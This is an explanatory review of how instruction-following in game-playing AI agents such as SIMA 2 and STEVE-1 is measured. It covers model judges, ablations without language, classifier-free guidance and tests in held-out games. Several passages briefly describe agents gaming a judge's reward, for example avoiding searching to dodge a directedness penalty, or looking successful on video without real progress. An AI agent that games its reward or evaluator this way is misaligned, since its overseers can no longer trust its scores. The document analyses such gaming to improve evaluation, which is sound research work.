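In the final test, a person gave the agent instructions and tried to take it through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of items a player has to collect or build to unlock later ones. The improved agent got significantly further than either SIMA or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour. A player advances in ASKA only by having the right materials and performing the right steps, so this test didn't depend on the judge, and an agent couldn't advance just by looking successful on video.

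This is good evidence that practice with a model judge taught the agent real skills. It doesn't validate the scores from the fixed-task experiment, because the agent that climbed the technology tree had trained on tasks from the task setter. Reaching a milestone also shows only that the agent completed a task, not that it adhered to the instructions. The one-hour limit leaves little time for long detours, but a person giving instructions throughout can steer the agent back whenever it strays.

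### Practising in generated worlds

The team repeated the process in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates explorable 3D scenes from text or images. The agent practised in urban scenes, mostly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where one task was to find a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in the natural scenes.

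The new scenes show that the agent had not just memorised its practice environments. They are less useful for ruling out mistakes by the judge, which may misjudge distance or miss a detour in a forest just as it does in a city. Genie 3 also has no technology tree to provide an independent measure and no conventional simulator with a list of object positions, so people would have to watch the recordings to confirm that the agent reached the mushroom and see what else it did on the way.

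### Agreement with people on game recordings

Other research groups have measured how closely model judges agree with people on game recordings. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4o to judge agents playing Minecraft. For each task, GPT-4o writes specific criteria and then applies them to frames from the video. It scores six aspects of performance separately, including task progress and "action control", which covers unrelated or unnecessary actions. SIMA 2's judge combines task progress and action control in one score.

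Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings. That figure covers the whole evaluation, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o detects unnecessary actions. They also found that GPT-4o judged less well without task-specific criteria. For a directedness score, such criteria could list the steps a task requires, so the judge doesn't penalise an agent for opening the crafting menu when it has to craft something.

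*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, does not count extra actions in its score. It tests agents in 5,734 small independent games and uses Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, as the judge. The judge looks for visible events, such as a rising score or a new level, and a fixed rule converts them into one of five levels of progress. The prompt states that more footage can only add events. It also includes an instruction to report deaths and repetitive behaviour, but neither lowers the progress level.

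Six people and the model judged the same 60 videos. The model was within one level of a person's rating 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent for two people. This measure is lenient because average progress in the main tests was mostly below level 1, and a judge that always answered "1" would be within one level of every rating from 0 to 2. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the model included, so the model agreed with the people only slightly less than they agreed with each other.

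Gemma-4-31B-it has over three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B, but its ratings were within one level of people's ratings only 77.3 percent of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will judge better, or that one model's agreement rate applies to another.

Varghese and colleagues showed the judge one frame per second, the same rate as Du and colleagues. At that rate, a menu open for half a second has a 50% chance of being missed. A judge with so few frames may work well for lasting results, such as a new level, but miss the short detours that SIMA's human judges were told to penalise.

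### Which errors model judges make

Judges can also mistake a failed task for a completed one. *RoboJudge* (2026) studied how models judge AI-generated videos of robots. The models often missed inconsistencies in objects and in how the robot interacted with them, and sometimes inferred that a task was complete although the final state was wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with human ratings before it was trained on the task, and 0.70 afterward. The same base model came close to human agreement in *PlaySuite*, where it had to report concrete events in real gameplay, so a judge that agrees well with humans on one kind of video may not do so on another.

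Research on agents that use ordinary software points to similar problems. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on 518 intermediate steps of desktop tasks. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge sometimes passed a step that looked successful in the agent's history when another window hid the actual result, much as menus cover the screen in games. It also marked some steps as failed because the agent reached the right state only briefly before switching windows.

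Video may make a judge less reliable. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of web agents on 25 tasks and chose the better one or called a tie. It agreed with people 79 percent of the time with only a text log of each agent's steps, 68 percent with the log and animated recordings, and 48 percent with only the recordings. It was more confident with only the recordings, despite being less accurate. The sample is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is a reason to check how much SIMA 2's judge would gain from a log of key presses. Such a log would also include extra key presses that had no visible effect.

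Differences in what people count as success could explain some of these disagreements, but *ManiTaskGen* (2025) suggests they don't explain all of them. Its human annotators agreed closely with one another on both whether a household task was feasible and whether an agent had completed it, but its model judges agreed with people less often about completion than about feasibility.

The most direct evidence on extra actions comes from web agents. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested whether models could separately recognise success, side effects and repetitive behaviour in an episode. The table shows each judge's precision (the share of its positive answers that were correct), then its recall (the share of true cases it found). All three judges worked from screenshots.

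| Judge | Success | Side effects | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% / 76% | 14% / 44% | 82% / 95% |
| GPT-4o | 68% / 80% | 8% / 90% | 79% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65% / 86% | 9% / 58% | 89% / 65% |

When GPT-4o reported a side effect, it was wrong more than nine times out of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reports were right more often, but it missed over half of the real cases. High precision is difficult here because side effects were rare. GPT-4o's figures imply that they occurred in at most about 8 percent of episodes, and if the true share was near that limit, GPT-4o reported them in nearly every episode. Precision would probably be higher in games if irrelevant actions are more common there.

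The models recognised repetition much better, perhaps because a judge can see it from the agent's behaviour alone. To recognise a side effect, a judge also has to work out what the instruction allowed. A directedness score requires the same kind of judgement, and false alarms do more damage when the score is also the reward. If the judge mistakes searching for wandering, an agent told to mine oxygen can raise its score by not looking around, and will then find oxygen only when some is already in view.

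## Experiments that test whether the instruction drives the behaviour

A single episode shows what the agent did after it received an instruction, but not what it would have done without one. Abi Raad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scene that contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. Only one task is obvious in this scene, so an agent could "cut the carrot on the cutting board" without using the instruction. A human judge would pass this episode, and so would a script that reads the simulator's state. The episode would even satisfy a strict rule against extra actions, because the agent only cut the carrot.

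Agents that learn by copying people are prone to doing what players usually do in a situation, regardless of the instruction, because that is what their training recordings show. To find out whether the instruction affects the behaviour, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Several instructions from one starting state

Abi Raad and colleagues recommend testing several instructions from the same starting state, which exposes an agent that relies on the scene instead of the instruction. Suppose the kitchen also has a pot and a sink, and researchers test four instructions from the same state: "cut the carrot", "put the carrot in the pot", "put the knife in the sink" and "turn around". An agent that always cuts the carrot and then stops would score 100 percent on the first instruction alone, but 25 percent across all four.

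This works only with a short time limit or a rule against extra actions. Otherwise, an agent that tries everything in the kitchen could pass all four tests.

Testing several instructions from one state also makes some extra actions easier to find. If the agent opens the fridge at the start of all four episodes, it probably does so out of habit. But an agent sitting at a table has to stand up for any of these tasks, so a researcher could list the actions that occur under every instruction and then check which ones the tasks require. This comparison would miss a habit that appears with only one instruction, such as rinsing the knife before cutting. The SIMA report doesn't describe such a comparison.

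### An agent trained without instructions

The SIMA team measured the effect of habit with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They trained a version of SIMA that received no language in training or in the tests, so it learned what people tend to do in each situation. Blanking the finished agent's instructions would have been quicker, but it would have measured habit less well, since that agent might have failed because blank instructions were unfamiliar.

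Some environments are harder than others, so the team divided each agent's score in an environment by the score of a specialist agent trained only on that environment. It then averaged the results with equal weight for each environment. The specialists score 100 percent by definition. In a chart published by Google DeepMind, SIMA scores about 165 percent and the agent without language scores just above 30 percent.

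SIMA scored about five times as high on this scale as the agent without language. It did not necessarily succeed five times as often, because the scale averages ratios from environments of different difficulty. In the separate No Man's Sky comparison with people, SIMA's success rate was 34 percent, about three times the 11 percent of the agent without language.

The team used permutation tests to check whether chance could explain the gap. Each test randomly reassigns the two agents' task scores many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. For the agent without language, every p-value was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The team trained this agent only once and SIMA three times, so the result doesn't show how much another run of this agent would have differed. But the gap is so large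 that another run probably would not have changed the conclusion.

Abi Raad and colleagues conclude from the large gap that SIMA uses language and that their tasks test whether it does. Such a gap is possible only if the agent responds to language and the tasks require it to. A small gap could have meant either that SIMA ignored its instructions or that it understood them but could work out the tasks from the scenes alone.

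This conclusion applies to the tasks as a whole. The agent without language still reached almost a third of the specialists' level, so some tasks can be done from habit. The published results are given for each environment but not for each task, so readers can't tell which ones. The team could use the agent without language to find these tasks, then drop them or add another instruction that starts from the same saved game.

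Google DeepMind describes the uninstructed agent's behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, the agent may gather resources, which players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. SIMA learned from recordings of the same kinds of play, so the same habits probably interfere with following instructions. The ablation doesn't show how often this happens, because SIMA could gather resources before every task and still score far above the uninstructed agent on tasks scored only on completion.

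### Giving the instruction more weight

SIMA uses a technique called classifier-free guidance to make its behaviour depend more on the instruction. Researchers originally developed the technique for image generators, to make pictures match their captions more closely. It works while the agent is playing. At each step, the network calculates logits, the raw scores that a standard formula converts into probabilities, once with the instruction and once without it. The agent then shifts its logits further in the direction in which the instruction had already moved them:

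$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\bigl(\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\bigr)$$

π stands for the logits, the dot marks the missing instruction, and λ is the guidance weight. When λ is 0, the agent uses its ordinary logits.

In this invented example, a user tells the agent to walk, but players in this spot usually mine. The agent chooses between the two actions.

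| | Logit for mining | Logit for walking | Chance of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.0 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Told to walk, weight 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Told to walk, weight 1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Told to walk, weight 2 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 95% |

The instruction alone raises the chance of walking from 14 to 45 percent, but the agent is still more likely to mine. With a weight of 1, the logit for mining becomes 1.2 + (1.2 − 2.0) = 0.4, and the logit for walking becomes 1.0 + (1.0 − 0.2) = 1.8. This raises the chance of walking to 80 percent without further training.

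The same formula in terms of probabilities shows which actions benefit:

$$p_{\text{CFG}}(a) \propto p(a \mid \text{image}, \text{language}) \left(\frac{p(a \mid \text{image}, \text{language})}{p(a \mid \text{image})}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The fraction is large for actions that the instruction makes much more likely. By Bayes' rule, these actions are also the best evidence of which instruction was given. Players in this spot mine regardless of their instructions, so mining is weak evidence of the instruction, and guidance makes mining less likely.

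The SIMA team tested guidance in Construction Lab, the Playhouse and WorldLab. Without guidance (a weight of 0), SIMA performed noticeably worse, but still significantly better than the agent without language. SIMA had therefore learned to respond to instructions during training, and guidance strengthened that response. The team charts the results but doesn't give percentages in the text.

The test didn't include commercial games, where there is more to do and habit may have more influence. It also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes guidance prevented. In many tasks in the three research worlds, an agent fails if it touches the wrong object, so the improvement could come from touching fewer wrong objects, completing more tasks or both.

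### Guidance in Minecraft

The SIMA team took the idea of using guidance in a game agent partly from *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023). STEVE-1 is a Minecraft agent built on VPT, an OpenAI model that learned from 70,000 hours of gameplay video. It takes its goal as text or a short video clip. Lifshitz and colleagues found that the agent often ignored its goal and fell back on the behaviour learned in VPT's training. They therefore hid the goal 10 percent of the time while training STEVE-1, so that the same network could produce logits with and without a goal.

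With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with a weight of 0. Performance peaked at weights of about 5 to 7 and then declined, probably partly because a high weight can favour actions that make little sense. For example, an action might have a 1 percent chance with the instruction and a 0.1 percent chance without it, while a sensible action has chances of 60 and 30 percent. With a weight of 5, guidance multiplies the first action's relative likelihood by 100,000 and the second's by only 32, so the agent nearly always chooses the first.

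The wood and dirt totals are the largest number of each item that software recorded in the agent's inventory during the episode. They don't measure adherence, because an agent told to get wood could also have dug up a lot of dirt without lowering its wood total.

Another experiment shows how much dirt the agent collected when the instruction asked for something else.

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
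|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| The request for dirt phrased in five ways | 26.7 |

Lifshitz and colleagues present these figures as evidence that detailed prompts work better. The figures also show that the instruction affects what the agent collects, because it picked up far more dirt when asked for it. The 2.7 blocks of dirt it collected when told to collect seeds were probably not needed for the task, since players normally get seeds by breaking grass. That figure is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 4.5). The last two rows show how much wording matters. The agent could collect more than 9 blocks, so a low score for "get dirt" doesn't show that it lacked the skill.

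The researchers also gave STEVE-1 video clips of 11 different goals, one at a time, and measured how close its behaviour came to each of the 11. For nine goals, the agent came closest when given the matching clip. In the exceptions, it mixed up similar tasks, confusing digging with getting dirt and swimming with going underwater. The researchers used MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft video with text, for this measurement. MineCLIP also encoded the goals for STEVE-1, so the agent and the scorer could share the same errors. The score used only the closest moment in each episode and ignored everything else the agent did.

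Such tests can miss mistakes if the alternative instructions are too different. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes punched the nearest animal instead. They describe such overgeneralisation as one of its most common mistakes. Comparing "punch a cow" with "dig a hole" would not reveal it, because the agent responds differently to the two. To catch this mistake, a test would have to put a cow and a pig in view and ask for each in turn.

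### How labels written after play teach extra actions

The uninstructed agent's habits come from how people play. Extra actions can also enter the training data through labels written after free play, which may not match what the player intended. Where each labelled stretch begins and ends also affects which extra actions are included.

Suppose a player is looking for their spaceship. They open the map, notice some oxygen nearby, mine it and continue to the ship. Later they label part of the recording "mine oxygen". If the labelled part starts when they open the map, the agent learns to open the map before mining, although the player opened it to find the ship. If the labelled part ends a few seconds too late, the agent learns to walk away after mining.

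Software divides most of SIMA 2's recordings into short sections, each with one instruction, so where it cuts them affects what the agent learns. If one in five sections labelled "mine oxygen" continues into the walk to the ship, an agent that copies them faithfully will start walking to the ship after about a fifth of its successes, and a judge who stops watching when the oxygen arrives won't see it.

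STEVE-1's training software picked random later moments in the recordings and treated everything leading up to each moment as a way of reaching it. If a player chopped down a tree and was facing a cow at the chosen moment, the network learned from the chopping as though it were part of finding the cow. Lifshitz and colleagues chose random moments for simplicity and to cover a wide range of goals, and suggest that future work could select more meaningful ones.

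Such labels are useful because they make large amounts of recorded play usable at low cost. With enough examples, accidental detours should also matter less. One player chops a tree on the way to a cow and another crosses a river, but nearly all of them walk towards the cow. More examples don't remove habits that many players share, though. If most players check the map before setting off, the agent will learn to check it too.

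Guidance doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In each row of this invented example, the agent chooses between the requested action and an unrequested one. The table shows the chance that it chooses the unrequested action.

| Unrequested action | No instruction | With instruction, weight 0 | With instruction, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining when told to walk | 86% | 55% | 20% |
| Fidgeting during any task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
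| Opening the map when told to mine oxygen | 5% | 20% | 54% |

Guidance reduces mining because the instruction to walk already makes mining less likely. It leaves fidgeting unchanged because people fidget whatever the instruction. It makes opening the map more common because the network learned from the faulty labels to associate the map with mining oxygen. The formula does not distinguish this from equipping a tool that the task requires.

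A better solution is to record the instruction before the action, as in sessions where one person instructs another. Ordinary conversation between players might also help. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) released 5,525 hours of Minecraft play by 232 people who could talk to one another while playing. The recordings include speech, key presses and mouse movements with millisecond timestamps, so researchers could check whether a request came before the action. They would first have to find the requests, because the players had no set tasks and could talk about anything.

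### How SIMA 2 tries to prevent extra actions

SIMA 2's training data includes live instructions and recordings of people doing preset tasks, where the player starts from a chosen game state with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe". These recordings should contain fewer actions left over from other tasks than free play does, though a player can still take a detour. *SIMA 2* doesn't give the proportion of each kind of data.

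SIMA 2 learns to stay still after a task from a small set of high-quality examples, each showing actions that carry out a single instruction, followed by a pause. Gemini Pro added internal reasoning and dialogue that fit what the player could see. The people in MIA's training recordings were idle for much of the time, but their pauses didn't necessarily mean that they had finished a task. STEVE-1's developers instead filtered out moments when the human players took no action.

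An agent trained on examples of stopping may mistake an unfinished task for a finished one and stand still. It therefore has to learn to recognise success as well as to stop.

If an agent is rewarded only for completing a task during reinforcement learning, it has little reason to avoid detours. It gets the same reward whether it goes straight to the oxygen or opens three menus first, provided it finishes in time. Some tasks therefore also have shaped rewards, which score aspects of behaviour besides the final result. The team added them to improve instruction-following and controllability, but *SIMA 2* doesn't specify what they reward.

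One possible scheme would give 1 point for getting the oxygen and subtract 0.1 for each unnecessary key press afterwards, so an agent that pressed four more keys would earn 0.6. Applying the same penalty before the agent gets the oxygen would be riskier, because the agent might stop searching to avoid pressing keys.

No published ablation isolates the effect of the examples of standing still or of the shaped rewards. *SIMA 2* compares the finished agent with the original SIMA and with Gemini models that had no gameplay training, but these agents differ in many ways, so the comparisons don't show how much either measure contributed. The team also compared SIMA 2 before and after reinforcement learning, but only on coding, mathematics and science questions, to check how much of Gemini's general ability it had kept.

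Four versions of the agent would be enough to separate the effects of the two measures: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. The team could then count the actions each version takes before, during and after a task. Some of SIMA 2's automatic tests already limit actions after completion, so the team can count at least those.

The team also reports no version of SIMA 2 trained without instructions, so the original SIMA's ablation is the only published one for either agent. Its result might not carry over to SIMA 2, because SIMA 2 can read on-screen text. In one demonstration in No Man's Sky, a user asks what some egg-shaped objects are made of, and the agent uses text on the screen to answer that they contain carbon. If a quest log displays "collect wood", SIMA 2 might work out the task without an instruction. A new ablation should therefore include scenes where the on-screen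 text suggests one task and the instruction specifies another.

### Swapping, scrambling and reversing instructions

Another way to test a trained agent is to keep the scene the same and change the instruction. Many recent experiments of this kind use simulated robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output movements. *SIMA 2* describes its agent as this type of model, so the results are relevant to games, although the robots work in much simpler scenes.

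*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with meaningless strings such as "xxx". The robot still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

The nonsense test alone doesn't prove that the robot ignores valid instructions, because "xxx" has no correct response. Replacing one valid instruction with another is a better test, since an agent that uses language should switch tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) did this in a study of 21,350 episodes, mainly with OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers kept the starting state fixed and gave the robot an instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They also degraded the instructions in six levels, from the original sentence to gibberish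 and an empty string. After each episode, they checked the completion conditions for every task to see whether the robot had done the new task, the old one or neither.

The study included two sets of tasks. In one, ten tasks share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the other, the tasks have the same goal but different layouts, so the robot can recognise the task from the layout alone. OpenVLA-OFT, a trained agent, ignored the instruction when the layout predicted the task, which is the same problem as in the example of the carrot in the kitchen.

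*LangForce* (2026) ran an ablation much like SIMA's but found that language made little difference. A robot model trained only on images succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model with language. The image-only model's success rate was thus 93 percent of the other's, whereas the uninstructed agent in No Man's Sky reached only about a third of SIMA's. The researchers attribute the small gap to using very similar scenes for training and testing. A robot tested only in such scenes could ignore its instructions and still score almost as well as one that followed them.

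The image can also override an instruction that the model seemed to follow. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a model moved in clearly different directions when given opposite instructions with the usual images. When the researchers substituted another image from the same scene, the score for how far apart the movements ended fell from 0.55 to 0.05.

These robot results don't show that SIMA 2 ignores its instructions. Its games contain far more objects and possible actions, and the team tests it from saved states that were not in its training data. But some game situations may resemble the robots' scenes. For example, SIMA 2's free-play recordings typically begin at the game's standard starting point, where most players probably do similar things. Giving the agent an unusual instruction there would be a good test of whether it follows the instruction or plays the opening as usual.

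There is less evidence from game agents, and neither SIMA report gives separate results for swapped or scrambled instructions. The SIMA 2 team did demonstrate reversed instructions, using a combined system in which Gemini Pro watches the game and sends instructions to SIMA 2. After the user said "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", the system went left when told "Go right", stayed on the ground when told to jump, and chose the item with the highest key number when asked to equip the one with the lowest.

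A system that acted only on habit would be unlikely to get all of these right, so the user's words clearly affected what it did. But the demonstration is a single session without a success rate, and Gemini Pro may have reversed the instructions before passing them on. If it turned "Go right" into "go left", SIMA 2 only had to follow an ordinary command. Repeating the session with SIMA 2 alone would show whether it could reverse the instructions itself. The team could also check whether SIMA 2 did anything besides the opposite action, such as opening a menu before going left.

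## Tests in games the agent was not trained on

An agent can appear to follow instructions in a game it trained on when it is only copying what players usually do there, because tests often ask for those same actions. If it never trained on a game, it has no recordings of people playing that game to copy. It may still carry over habits from other games, but it depends more on the instruction. SIMA's developers ran tests in games held out of training in 2024 and again for SIMA 2, with quite different designs.

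### Leaving one environment out

In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues trained separate versions of SIMA, each on all the environments but one, and tested each version in the environment left out. They call these agents zero-shot because the agents had not practiced acting in that environment. They compared each agent with the environment's specialist, whose score again counts as 100 percent, and with the agent trained without language.

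The zero-shot agents beat the agent without language in almost every environment, and in some they matched or exceeded the specialist. The first result is better evidence of instruction following, because the agent without language had apparently trained in all the environments, including the one under test, and so had learned what players there tend to do. The zero-shot agents had not trained on that game, but they received the instruction and still did better.

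Matching a specialist is a modest achievement because the specialists were not very good. The main SIMA agent, trained on many environments at once, beat them by 67 percent on average. In Goat Simulator 3, the specialist also had little training data. To keep it from overfitting, the team tested it every 200,000 training steps and kept the best version, from step 400,000, while the other agents trained for 1.2 million steps. Choosing the best version favours the specialist, but it can't make up for the limited data.

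The team trained each zero-shot agent only once, so the result in any single environment could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky training run. Luck is a less likely explanation for the pattern across environments.

### Which skills transferred

Most of the skills that transferred are common to many games. The agents could follow instructions such as "go down the hill", and they could sometimes identify an object by its colour and grab it. Red looks much the same in any game, and most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact. The agents fell short on skills specific to the new environment.

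Abi Raad and colleagues found that where the zero-shot agent and the specialist had similar scores, the specialist was better at game-specific interactions and the zero-shot agent at common skills. Total scores could hide this difference. For example, on a test with ten common tasks and ten game-specific ones, a zero-shot agent that completed eight common tasks and two game-specific ones would score 50 percent, as would a specialist that completed four common tasks and six game-specific ones.

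The zero-shot agent did especially well in WorldLab, where a relatively large share of the tasks tests general skills such as recognising objects by colour. Of these skills, colour recognition is the most relevant to adherence because it helps an agent avoid the wrong target. But WorldLab also runs on the same engine as the other research worlds, so its objects may behave in ways familiar to the agent. The WorldLab specialist, whose score counts as 100 percent, had learned partly from older versions of the environment, which probably lowered that score.

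The zero-shot agents had never acted in their held-out games, but in some cases their vision models had been trained on images from those games. SIMA processes images with two pretrained models, one that matches images with text and one that predicts video. The team had already fine-tuned these on images from some of its environments, and the zero-shot agents used the same models. The team used no data from Goat Simulator 3 for this fine-tuning, and the zero-shot agent still performed about as well as the specialist there, so familiarity with the images can't explain all of the transfer.

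Comparing SIMA with the leave-one-out agents could also have shown where extra actions come from. If SIMA opens the starship menu before mining in No Man's Sky but a version never trained on that game doesn't, SIMA probably learned the habit from No Man's Sky players. If both versions wander before starting a task, the habit is more general. The team had the recordings for this comparison but published only success rates.

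### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

*SIMA 2* takes a simpler approach, training one agent and keeping two games out of all its training, including the reinforcement learning stage. One was ASKA, the Viking survival game in which the agent later learned from its own attempts. The other was Minecraft, through the MineDojo benchmark. The team selected 50 MineDojo tasks covering combat, mining and crafting, and prepared 15 starting configurations for each.

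The two games differ in how new they are to SIMA 2. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal of text about Minecraft and many pictures of it, so MineDojo tests whether the agent can act on that knowledge. ASKA has been on sale only since June 2024, in an unfinished early-access version, and there is far less material about it for a model to learn from.

In ASKA, the original SIMA could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up something right beside it. SIMA 2 could also find a campfire and read button labels to choose the correct ones in menus it had never seen. In Minecraft, SIMA succeeded at two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 succeeded at 26, including collecting coal, cobblestone and logs and fighting zombies and skeletons. The team suspects that SIMA struggled with Minecraft's abstract, blocky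 look and lacked the necessary knowledge of the game.

The team charts the success rates of both agents but writes only that SIMA 2 was ahead by "over 10%" in each game, presumably meaning percentage points. The Minecraft task counts limit the possible scores. If every configuration counts equally, an agent that succeeds at only two of 50 task types can't score above 4 percent, even if it never fails at those two. By the same reasoning, SIMA 2 can't score above 52 percent, and with a lead of over ten points it must score above 10 percent.

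The Decoder's news article *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* gives higher success rates in the new games, 45 to 75 percent for SIMA 2 and 15 to 30 percent for SIMA. The SIMA figures can't be right for Minecraft, where it succeeded at only two task types. The SIMA 2 figures fit badly with the team's view that the agent was approaching the level of beginners, who completed about a third of the ASKA tasks they tried and a fifth of the Minecraft ones.

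The wording suggests that a task type counts toward the 26 if the agent succeeds at it at least once. If so, the count is generous, because an agent with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. So 26 of 50 types shows breadth, but it's weak evidence of reliability.

It is also doubtful that the original SIMA's two successes had much to do with the instructions. An agent can easily dig up dirt by accident in Minecraft. STEVE-1, described in the previous section, collected some when told to collect seeds. Spiders often attack the player, and an agent that keeps clicking the left mouse button may well hit one. Testing an agent trained without language would have shown how often such accidents happen, but the team reports no such test for either held-out game. SIMA 2's successes are much harder to explain as accidents, because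 no single habit is likely to produce coal, logs and a dead skeleton.

### First attempts by people

The team recruited video game players who had never played these two games, since people experienced in them would be an unfair comparison for an agent in its first hour of a game. The recruits received written instructions on the controls and core mechanics, but no help with particular tasks.

Within two or three tasks, even these beginners had learned how the game worked and how its world was laid out, so the team counted only their first attempts, on a representative subset of the tasks.

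| Game | Tasks in the subset | Success on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA | 25 | about 32% |
| Minecraft (MineDojo) | 16 | about 19% |

These samples are small. The percentages match 8 successes out of 25 and 3 out of 16, which is what one attempt per task would give. If the team calculated them that way, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 17 to 52 percent for ASKA and from 7 to 43 percent for Minecraft. Two more successes in Minecraft would have raised the rate from 19 to 31 percent. The figures show that the tasks are hard for newcomers, but they are too imprecise to rank an agent against people.

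*SIMA 2* also cautions against reading much into the comparison, because people more often failed by running out of time, whereas the agents failed by exploring poorly. Extra time might have let some of the people finish without helping the agents. The team leaves a count of these failures to future work.

Both kinds of failure lower the completion rate, but neither is a failure to adhere to instructions, so the drop in success from familiar to unfamiliar games doesn't show that the agent adheres to them less.

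### Gemini without game training

SIMA 2's success in new games could come from its game training or from Gemini's earlier training. Gemini models without game training scored only 3.2 and 7.0 percent, but this is only indirect evidence, because they were tested in the ten environments where SIMA 2 had trained.

The untrained Gemini model had never practised acting in any of these ten environments, so they were unfamiliar games for it too, and it nearly always failed. This shows that general knowledge isn't enough to play with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2's successes in ASKA probably depended on both motor skills from its game training and Gemini's knowledge of what a campfire looks like. Running the untrained models on the ASKA and Minecraft tasks would help to separate the two contributions.

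Game training also weakens some of Gemini's abilities. After both training stages, SIMA 2 scored lower than its base model, in relative terms, by 19.5 percent on hard science questions, 15.4 percent on competition mathematics and 8.4 percent on programming. The team considers these declines modest. None of the three tests covers everyday knowledge of objects or games, which an agent in an unfamiliar game needs most.

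### The Gunk and the Genie 3 worlds

The team also tried SIMA 2 in environments where they didn't measure success rates. In The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game, the player clears a planet of black and red sludge with a handheld suction device. A person gave SIMA 2 instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes, up to a checkpoint called the Campsite, where the team chose to stop. The agent scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. It worked out how to use the suction device from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen.

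This shows that SIMA 2 can learn an unfamiliar control from the game's own prompts, but the team doesn't report the number of attempts, failed instructions or corrections, so we can't tell how often the agent would succeed. The opening of a story-driven game also tends to offer few ways to go wrong, and the person giving instructions could correct the agent, as in the ASKA technology-tree test. An agent that absorbs the gunk while the screen displays "ABSORB" may also be following the on-screen prompt as much as the user's instruction.

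The Genie 3 worlds have no story to guide the agent, and the team generated them for the test, so none of the scenes can have been in the training data. SIMA 2 walked to requested points of interest in photorealistic cities and landscapes, although its game training included nothing photorealistic. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* calls its actions there sensible and meaningful, which is a description rather than a measurement.

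Most of these tasks were navigation, so the agent could do little beyond what was asked except take a roundabout route. There may also have been few wrong places to go. If the experimenters had the target in mind when they wrote the description of a world, the target may be the most prominent thing in the scene. A better test of adherence would be to ask the agent to go to several destinations in the same generated street. The later practice sessions in Genie 3 did produce scores, but a Gemini judge assigned them.

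### Whether exploration counts as irrelevant action

In an unfamiliar game, a fair judge has to allow for what the agent could know as well as what it could see. Suppose an agent new to ASKA is told to open the workshop hut menu. It presses one key and gets the map, presses another and gets the inventory, then finds the right menu. Opening the map and inventory would be unnecessary for an experienced player, but trying different keys is a sensible way for a newcomer to carry out the instruction.

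The allowance needs a limit, or any wandering would count as exploration. One reasonable limit is to allow only actions from which the agent could learn something new about the task. It could learn something by opening the inventory for the first time, but usually not by opening it again right away. Picking berries on the way to a campfire reveals nothing about where the campfire is.

An agent that doesn't know which recipe makes an axe could find out by crafting everything on the list. This exploration is relevant to "craft an axe", but it uses up materials the user may have wanted to keep. Looking around or opening a menu is easy to undo, so it makes sense to judge it more leniently than actions that use up resources.

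SIMA 2 keeps only a short history of what it has seen so that it can respond quickly, which makes instruction adherence harder to judge. If it opens the same wrong menu twice, the first visit may no longer be in that history. The second visit is still wasted for the user, but fixing the problem would require a longer memory, and more training on obeying instructions would probably not help.

SIMA 2's commentary might help a judge tell whether the agent is searching for its target or has wandered off task. When told to find a campfire in ASKA, it said it would start by looking around. It then said it saw a possible campfire in the distance and would go and check, and on arrival it reported that it had found one. Its next actions matched each statement. The commentary doesn't prove why the agent acted, though, because the agent learned to narrate from examples in which Gemini Pro had written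 reasoning to fit actions already recorded. It could also learn to produce a plausible explanation for a detour. A mismatch would be more informative, for instance if the agent announced a search and then started crafting.

### Which strict rules applied

The two rounds of held-out tests differ in what they did about extra actions.

| Held-out test | Scored from | Published rule on extra actions |
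|---|---|---|
| 2024, research worlds | Simulator state | Touching a distractor fails the episode in many tasks |
| 2024, commercial games | Screen text and human judges | Judges fail irrelevant first actions; text checks don't |
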